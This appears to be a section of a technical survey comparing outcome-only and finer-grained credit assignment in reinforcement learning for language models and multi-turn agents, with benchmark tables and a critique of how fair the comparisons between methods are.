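Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied whether outcomes contain enough information to learn from. They start with $n$ recorded episodes of $H$ steps, each labelled only with its total reward. They then look for a step-level reward function $\hat r$ whose sum over each episode best matches that total. Their Theorem 1 says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

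$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

$J(\pi)$ is the policy's true expected reward, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the estimate from the learned step rewards. $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, and the true one must be among them. The coverage ratio $C(\pi)$ is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often $\pi$ takes an action in a state to how often that pair appears in the recorded data. The symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant.

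This result is surprising because errors in the learned step rewards can cancel. If $\hat r$ is 0.3 too high on one step and 0.3 too low on the next, the total is still right. But when episodes enter and leave the same state by different routes, errors before that state can't always cancel errors after it.

Standard guarantees for learning from true step rewards depend on the same coverage ratio. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, apart from factors that grow as a power of the number of steps $H$. Those factors can be large, since $n$ has to grow eightfold to keep the bound fixed when $H$ doubles.

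The theorem also depends on different routes leading to the same state. This doesn't happen in ordinary text generation, because the state includes every earlier token. Suppose a task has 20 choices between two options, the policy that produced the data picks each option half the time, and the new policy always picks the first. The coverage ratio is 2 if the state doesn't record earlier choices, but if it does, the ratio reaches $2^{20}$, or about a million, at the last choice. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for token-level language models their ratio essentially becomes the ratio for whole episodes. Process supervision has the same ratio, so outcome supervision is still no harder in this comparison, but the guarantee becomes too weak to be useful for either.

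The theorem applies only to recorded data and does not cover how efficiently PPO or GRPO uses that data. Jia and colleagues suggest that any practical advantage of process supervision probably comes from limitations of the algorithms. VinePPO's results fit that view, since the method improved on PPO without new step labels.

For agents that collect their own data, whether outcome rewards are enough for efficient learning depends on the problem. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes under certain conditions. They also construct a two-step problem in which the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters $d$. With a reward after each step, that number grows only as about $d^2$.

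Jia and colleagues also prove that the exact advantage function of any policy can serve as a step reward without changing which policy is best. The expected sum of a fixed policy's advantages along a new policy's episodes equals the new policy's expected return minus the fixed policy's, so maximising that sum maximises the original reward. Using $Q$ values as step rewards can change which policy is best, because it can favour a long, uncertain solution over a short, correct one. For example, five steps with a value of 0.5 add up to 2.5, while two steps with a value of 1 add up to only 2.

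Outcome rewards may also teach a model to check steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a model that writes out its reasoning before predicting an outcome. If the prediction is accurate, and the outcome depends closely on which steps are correct, the reasoning must contain information about the steps. It may not if the model can predict the outcome from a superficial clue, or if wrong steps often lead to right answers.

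### Which conditions go with a gain?

Zhang avoids ranking methods across papers because their set-ups differ too much, so comparisons within one study are the safest guide.

Finer credit seems to help more when responses can be longer. S3AC made 1% fewer errors than GRPO-X with a response limit of 3,072 tokens, and at least 15% fewer with limits of 50,000 or more. The gains of 0.6 and 1.9 points for the two 1.5B models also fit this pattern, but those models differed in starting ability and training data. VinePPO improved results with a limit of only 1,024 tokens, so long responses aren't essential.

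The evidence on model size is weaker. S3AC's largest gains came with its largest models, which also wrote the longest responses, so we can't separate the effect of model size from that of response length. VinePPO saved more time with its 1.1B model than with its 7B model.

A critic can estimate a prompt's difficulty and assign credit within a response. The difficulty estimate is less useful when each prompt gets a group of attempts, because the group's average reward already reflects difficulty. On two of the three models, S3AC's lead over the best method without a critic was larger with single attempts than with groups, but on R1-Distill-1.5B it led with groups and trailed with single attempts.

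The best evidence comes from experiments that varied the quality of the step signal while holding most other things fixed. VinePPO's accuracy rose as Kazemnejad and colleagues increased the number of continuations from one to three to nine, and training became faster overall. Venkatraman and colleagues' method went from slightly worse than GRPO to better when they gave the critic more information. Developers can check the signal early in training by having the critic rank possible next steps and comparing its choices with the results of fresh continuations. If the critic does little better than chance, GRPO will probably achieve similar results with less compute.

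## Do finer rewards beat outcome-only rewards in multi-turn agent tasks?

In most agent studies, methods that give each turn its own credit beat methods that give every turn in an episode the same credit, in one case by almost 50 percentage points. Dividing credit further, among the tokens of a turn, has produced smaller and less certain gains. Most of these experiments keep a single reward at the end of the episode and change only how training divides it. A few also add rewards for individual turns, and their results depend heavily on the algorithm and on what the extra rewards measure.

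### The benchmarks

| Benchmark | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Does household chores in a text simulator |
| WebShop | Buys a product that fits an instruction |
| ScienceWorld | Carries out school science experiments in a text simulator |
| Sokoban | Pushes a box onto a target square, without being able to pull it back |
| TextWorld | Completes quests in computer-generated text adventures |
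| BrowseComp-Plus, GAIA, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | Answers hard questions with the help of a search tool |
| Claw-Eval | Completes tasks with software tools |
| Automation Bench | Automates a piece of work, after which a program checks the end state |
| SWE-Gym | Fixes bugs and adds features in real software |

Scores from different studies aren't comparable, even when the benchmark has the same name. On ALFWorld, *VETTA* uses 140 tasks from the "seen" split, while Ma and colleagues use 134 tasks from the "unseen" split and weight the six types of chore equally. VETTA's 95.5% and FACTOR's 92.0% therefore don't show which method is better.

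### One grade per episode or one per turn

GiGPO keeps GRPO's groups of attempts and adds a comparison between actions taken from the same state, so it isolates the effect of turn-level credit fairly well. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, as quoted in *VETTA*, the added comparison raised a 1.5-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 72.8% to 86.1% on ALFWorld and from 56.8% to 67.4% on WebShop. A 7-billion-parameter agent improved from 77.6% to 90.2% on ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 75.2% on WebShop.

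In the Turn-PPO paper, Li and colleagues compared GRPO with two kinds of PPO, one that treats each token as an action and one that treats each turn as an action. These are average rewards, not success rates, and "crash" means that training failed:

| Task and model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, 3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, 1.7B without long reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
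| WebShop, 1.7B with long reasoning | Crash | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, 3B | Crash | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, 7B | Crash | 2.90 | 3.74 |

PPO kept working on WebShop, where GRPO crashed. Li and colleagues tried three changes to prevent the crash: no longer dividing by the standard deviation, dropping the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and using more tasks with fewer attempts at each. Only the last change helped, and it just delayed the crash. They attribute the crash to the uniform advantage and to noise in estimates based on sampled attempts, but they didn't test these two causes separately.

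Turn-PPO's lead over token-level PPO is tiny on WebShop and larger on Sokoban. The lead isn't due to turn-level credit alone, because Turn-PPO also clips whole turns, and Li and colleagues tuned its discount and trace parameter but kept both at 1 for token-level PPO.

GRPO is also only one form of outcome-only training, and sometimes a weak one. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, compared several algorithms on TextWorld. RLOO, like GRPO, compares whole attempts at the same task, while their PPO has a token-level critic. These are the percentages of quests completed:

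| Quest and model | Untrained | GRPO | RLOO | Token-level PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps, 1.5B | 15 | 18 | 51 | 88 |
| 8 steps, 1.5B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 59 |
| 4 steps, 7B | 65 | 79 | 97 | 98 |
| 8 steps, 7B | 28 | 36 | 47 | 72 |

On the short quests with the 7B model, PPO beat GRPO by 19 points but RLOO by only one. Comparing PPO with GRPO alone would therefore make the critic's benefit look large, even though RLOO, another outcome-only method, nearly matched PPO. On the longer quests, PPO led both methods by at least 25 points. Those quests also have more rooms and objects, so length may not be the only reason for the larger lead.

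### VETTA on four benchmarks

*VETTA* compares every level of credit on Sokoban and ScienceWorld, with all methods trained by the same team on the same number of episodes. The Sokoban agent is a 3-billion-parameter model that sees the board as an image, and the ScienceWorld agent has 7 billion parameters. Sokoban's sparse reward is 10 for solving the puzzle. The dense version also charges 0.1 per step, pays 1 when a box enters a target and takes 1 away when it leaves. These are the success rates:

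| Method | Unit of credit | Sokoban, sparse (%) | Sokoban, dense (%) | ScienceWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Episode | 28.7 | 60.9 | 38.1 |
| GiGPO | Episode and turn | 63.8 | 47.7 | 40.2 |
| Token-level PPO | Token | 35.4 | 29.2 | 40.6 |
| Turn-PPO | Turn | 78.1 | 78.7 | 50.7 |
| VETTA | Turn and token | 84.9 | 80.7 | 52.2 |

Turn-PPO beat GRPO by 49.5 points with the sparse reward and by 17.7 with the dense one. Token-level PPO also has a critic, but it did far worse than Turn-PPO with both rewards and came last with the dense one, so the finest credit isn't always the best. VETTA clips token by token and did better than Turn-PPO, so Turn-PPO's way of clipping can't be necessary for good results.

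GRPO and GiGPO swapped ranks when the reward changed, which is hard to explain. With only one box, pushing it onto the target also solves the puzzle, so the dense reward amounts to a larger reward for success and a small penalty for every step. GRPO could then learn from groups in which every attempt succeeds but some take longer. That might explain GRPO's rise, but GiGPO also compares episodes this way, and its success rate fell by 16 points. Each method had only one training run per reward, so another run might rank the two differently.

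VETTA's lead over Turn-PPO is much less certain than both methods' lead over GRPO. On the 128 Sokoban boards, VETTA leads by about nine boards with the sparse reward and three with the dense one. On ScienceWorld, it leads by 1.5 points, but each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points from the choice of the 1,819 test tasks alone.

VETTA's lead on both ALFWorld and WebShop was smaller with the larger model. With the 1.5B model, VETTA succeeded on 91.9% of ALFWorld tasks and 73.8% of WebShop tasks, 5.8 and 6.4 points above GiGPO, the next-best method. With the 7B model, it succeeded on 95.5% and 76.0%, which was 1.2 points above Turn-PPO on ALFWorld and 1.2 points above token-level PPO on WebShop. Those leads correspond to about two tasks out of 140 on ALFWorld and six out of 500 on WebShop.

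The WebShop result also depends on the strength of VETTA's token correction. At the setting that worked best on ALFWorld, the 1.5B agent scored below GiGPO on WebShop.

### Search and automation

Ren and colleagues tested MPO on longer and more practical tasks. They compared it with two outcome-only methods, GRPO and GSPO, and three methods with token-level critics, PPO, VAPO and SAO. Each cell gives the percentage of tasks solved in one attempt, first for a 4-billion-parameter model and then for a 30-billion-parameter one:

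| Method | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA | HLE | Automation Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.3 / 41.8 | 33.9 / 31.0 | 8.5 / 8.3 | 4.3 / 5.0 |
| GSPO | 38.6 / 40.2 | 34.3 / 35.3 | 9.3 / 8.6 | 5.2 / 6.2 |
| PPO | 40.9 / 45.2 | 31.7 / 35.7 | 7.2 / 8.3 | 11.7 / 14.2 |
| VAPO | 43.2 / 46.7 | 33.9 / 38.3 | 7.5 / 9.3 | 11.5 / 13.8 |
| SAO | 43.8 / 45.4 | 35.6 / 39.6 | 8.2 / 9.9 | 12.1 / 14.2 |
| MPO | 48.1 / 50.3 | 39.5 / 43.4 | 9.9 / 10.0 | 13.3 / 15.0 |

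Critics made the biggest difference on Automation Bench, where all three token-level critics more than doubled the success rate of the outcome-only methods. The untrained models solved almost none of these tasks. A critic may help training make better use of the few successes that occur, though it can't create successes if the agent never has any.

On HLE, the pattern reversed for the smaller model. With one attempt, GRPO and GSPO both beat all three token-level critics. With three attempts, SAO overtook GSPO (14.2% against 13.7%) but trailed GRPO slightly. With the 30B model, VAPO and SAO beat both outcome-only methods even on a single attempt. The differences are around one point, so they are weak evidence that critics are poorly suited to HLE, but they show that a token-level critic doesn't guarantee an improvement.

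MPO did best in every column. Its lead over the best alternative ranges from 3.6 to 4.3 points on BrowseComp-Plus and GAIA, but is only 0.1 points on HLE with the larger model. On Claw-Eval with the 4B model, MPO completed 51.7% of tasks in all three attempts, PPO 50.8% and GSPO 49.4%. With the 30B model, the figures were 58.4% for MPO, 57.2% for SAO and 52.6% for GRPO.

The same experiments tested turn-level credit directly by removing MPO's token correction. With the 4B model, this version still beat ordinary PPO, which uses a basic token-level critic, by 1.0, 2.5 and 0.7 points on the three search benchmarks. It lost on all three to SAO, which had the best token-level critic tested.

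Ren and colleagues tested whether finer credit helps an agent solve more questions or only makes it more consistent on those it can already solve. They gave the 4B agents 32 attempts per question and counted the questions solved at least once. The agent trained with MPO solved 75.9% on BrowseComp-Plus, 69.9% on GAIA and 34.0% on HLE, which was 3.6, 5.8 and 5.8 points above the better of GRPO and PPO. It could therefore solve some questions that the GRPO and PPO agents rarely or never solved. With the 30B model, the result depended on the benchmark and the number of attempts.

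### FACTOR's controlled comparison

Ma and colleagues provide the best-replicated comparison. They trained GRPO, SERL and FACTOR three times each with the same 7B model, data split and number of updates, and evaluated the final checkpoint:

| Method | ALFWorld (%) | WebShop (%) | ScienceWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75.4 | 64.3 | 35.5 |
| SERL | 89.8 | 80.0 | 44.7 |
| FACTOR | 92.0 | 82.4 | 48.9 |

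FACTOR beat SERL in all nine pairs of runs with the same random seed. The 95% confidence intervals for its lead are 0.8 to 3.8 points on ALFWorld, 0.9 to 4.2 on WebShop and 2.2 to 6.4 on ScienceWorld. These intervals are approximate because each method had only three runs. FACTOR also beat SERL with a 14B model from the same family, by 0.8, 0.9 and 2.7 points, and with an 8B Llama model, by 2.1, 1.9 and 2.9 points, without retuning.

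Finer credit is not the main reason for the much larger gap between GRPO and the other two methods. SERL and FACTOR also train the agent to imitate their teacher through a separate loss. When Ma and colleagues kept that loss but gave SERL's tokens equal weights, success was still 88.7%, 78.8% and 42.6%, which is 7 to 15 points above GRPO. The token weights added only 1.1 to 2.1 points more.

FACTOR also needs 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment as SERL and 1.25 times as much running time. To train its critic, it restores two earlier points in each episode and plays four continuations from each. Ma and colleagues gave SERL 188 updates instead of 150 to match FACTOR's running time, and FACTOR still led by 1.6, 1.8 and 3.6 points. Matching the number of interactions would take about 525 updates, which they didn't try. The extra interactions matter little in a fast simulator.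 On a live website they could be the main expense, and it may not be possible to restore the site to an earlier point.

Fewer continuations may give much of the benefit, but the evidence conflicts. In their main text, Ma and colleagues report that using one restored point and two continuations gives an average gain over SERL of 1.8 points. The scores in their appendix imply a gain of only 0.7 points for the same setting. The gain from the full budget is about 3 points in both the main text and the appendix.

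### Adding rewards for individual turns

GRPO can use turn rewards only by adding them up, so it can't credit the specific turns that earned them. In GEM, Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with turn-level PPO and REINFORCE in eight environments. They also tested return batch normalisation (ReBN), their version of REINFORCE with normalised turn returns. GRPO did reasonably well on puzzles that take a single response, but fell behind in games such as Sudoku and number guessing, which give rewards during play. The gap was smaller on question-answering and maths tasks with tools, where rewards are sparser.

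Turn-level PPO got the most reward in the long Sudoku game but did poorly in Minesweeper, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that accurate critics are hard to train. ReBN, which has no critic, matched or beat PPO and GRPO overall. But if the only reward comes at the end and $\gamma=1$, every turn in an episode has the same return, so ReBN gives them all the same credit, as GRPO does.

In Wei and colleagues' one-search trivia task, an agent trained using GRPO with only a terminal reward stopped using the search tool and gave no exact answers. An instruction-tuned version of the model had answered 15.6% of questions exactly without this training. Adding turn rewards to the final reward was enough to prevent the failure, so the extra information mattered, although the timing of the turn rewards also made a large difference.

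Per-turn rewards made much less difference when the agent could search several times. PPO with per-turn rewards averaged 44.7% exact answers on seven question sets, compared with 43.2% for PPO with only an outcome reward. The average gain was 2.1 points on questions that combine several facts and 0.6 points on simpler questions. Per-turn rewards also raised the share of correctly formatted responses from 89.5% to 99.9%. This could explain part of the gain in correct answers, because formatting mistakes can prevent an answer from being scored, as Wei and colleagues note.

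More frequent rewards aren't always better. On one set of TextWorld tasks, Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a 7B agent with rewards at three different frequencies:

| Average steps per reward | PPO success (%) | RLOO success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10.22 | 41 | 35 |
| 2.89 | 29 | 55 |
| 1.17 | 58 | 55 |

The untrained agent succeeded 29% of the time, so PPO lost its entire gain in the middle setting, while the same setting raised RLOO's success rate by 20 points. If RLOO compared total rewards, as it usually does, it improved because it had more information about each attempt, not because it assigned credit more finely within the attempt. Wang and Ammanabrolu conclude that developers need to match the reward frequency to the algorithm. PPO's fall and recovery could also be due to the quality of the intermediate rewards or chance differences between runs.

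They found a larger effect on SWE-Gym, where they trained an 8B agent with GRPO. The agent's success rate rose from 4% to 4.2% when it was rewarded only for passing every test, and to 22% when the reward was the share of tests passed. Tests written by AI judges worked less well, with success rates of 7.2% and 9.3%.

Rewarding the share of tests passed often helps in practice, but this isn't evidence for turn-level credit, because that share appears to be a single score for the finished work. Wang and Ammanabrolu also evaluate SWE-Gym agents by the share of tests passed, so the more successful agent had trained on the measure they report.

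### How fair are the comparisons?

Three questions matter most: whether the methods had the same budget, whether the baseline was strong, and whether the result would survive another training run. None of the main studies does well on all three:

| Study | Training runs per method | Checkpoint | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VETTA* | One | Last | Borrowed GRPO and GiGPO scores on ALFWorld and WebShop |
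| Ren and colleagues | One | Best of each run | No measure of variation between runs |
| Ma and colleagues | Three | Last | 3.5 times as many interactions as SERL |
| Wei and colleagues | Five for the search learning curves | Last, or last before a collapse | Several baselines from other papers |

GRPO's scores on ALFWorld show why Zhang's survey doesn't rank methods across papers. For a 7B agent trained with GRPO, Feng and colleagues report 77.6%, Ma and colleagues 75.4%, and Peng and colleagues, who introduced HiPER, 85.4%. This 10-point range is larger than most of the gains papers claim for finer credit, so a new method can look good just because it is compared with a low baseline score taken from another paper.

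The name "PPO" can be just as misleading. In the GiGPO experiments, PPO copies the episode's reward to the end of every response and runs GAE separately within each one. *VETTA* also tests a version that carries credit across turns. On WebShop with a 7B model, that version reached 74.8%, compared with a borrowed score of 68.7% for the first version. The set-ups differ in other ways, but comparing against only the first version would have made token-level credit look weaker.

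The spreads in *VETTA* come from testing one trained agent with three random seeds, so they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs. For example, the 7B model's result on ALFWorld has a spread of only 0.4 points, but a second agent trained in the same way could easily differ by more than that.

The MPO scores that Ren and colleagues report have the same limitation. Picking the best checkpoint also favours a method whose performance fluctuates more, even if its typical checkpoint is no better. MPO wins on all 18 measures, but this is weaker evidence than 18 independent wins because the measures come from only six training experiments, covering two model sizes on three kinds of task. For example, all the search scores for a given model size come from one training run. Winning all six is still unlikely to be luck, but the size of each gain is uncertain.

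Methods that train on the same number of episodes may also train on different numbers of tasks. In the Sokoban and ScienceWorld experiments of *VETTA*, every method trained on 128 episodes per update, but GRPO and GiGPO made eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, while the PPO methods and VETTA attempted 128 tasks once each. Li and colleagues found that PPO worked best with one attempt per task, while GRPO needed several. Training on more tasks is a benefit of having a critic, but it is separate from the benefit of dividing credit more finely within an episode.

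### When does finer credit help?

Longer episodes seem to favour it. Ma and colleagues grouped ALFWorld episodes from one training run by the number of actions:

| Actions in the episode | Share of episodes | FACTOR's lead over SERL (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 18% | 0.4 |
| 6 to 10 | 34% | 1.4 |
| 11 to 20 | 31% | 3.4 |
| 21 or more | 17% | 5.6 |

The trend is unsurprising, since a single grade gives less information about each action when an episode has more actions. But 17% of 134 tasks is about 23, so a lead of 5.6 points in that group is little more than one task. The agent's choices also affect episode length, so the groups may not contain the same tasks for both methods.

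Ma and colleagues also point to FACTOR's larger gain on ScienceWorld, the benchmark with the longest episodes. But the gain there is the smallest of the three benchmarks when measured as the share of SERL's failures that FACTOR removed, which was 22% on ALFWorld, 12% on WebShop and 8% on ScienceWorld. The TextWorld results are better evidence that episode length matters, because PPO's lead over RLOO with the 7B model grew from one point on four-step quests to 25 points on eight-step ones.

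It is less clear how reward frequency affects the benefit of finer credit. In Sokoban, Turn-PPO's lead over GRPO was much larger with the sparse reward, but in GEM, GRPO did worst in games with frequent rewards. The two results are compatible if the frequent rewards carried different information. Sokoban's dense reward mostly subtracted the same amount for every step, so it did little to show which moves were good. Rewards in the GEM games can differ from turn to turn, and GRPO loses that information by adding them up. Finer credit should therefore help both when a critic has to estimate missing feedback and when the environment gives useful feedback on particular turns.

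Turn-level credit also needs turns whose results show whether the agent is making progress. ALFWorld often provides such turns, and Turn-PPO nearly matched VETTA there with the 7B model. On WebShop, where the wording within a turn may matter more, token-level PPO came closest to VETTA among the PPO methods. Two benchmarks can't establish a rule, but they suggest trying turn-level credit first where each response visibly changes the environment.

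Finally, the critic has to be trained well. Li and colleagues found that its learning rate had to be about 5 to 10 times the policy's, or training could stall or diverge. For FACTOR, Ma and colleagues compared the critic's credits with estimates from 16 fresh continuations. The two agreed on whether an action helped or hurt 77% of the time early in training and 89% later. A critic can still be useful well before it is accurate. When FACTOR used its critic from the first update instead of waiting ten updates, its success rate fell by 1.1 points on ALFWorld and WebShop and by 1.5 on ScienceWorld, but it still beat SERL on all three.
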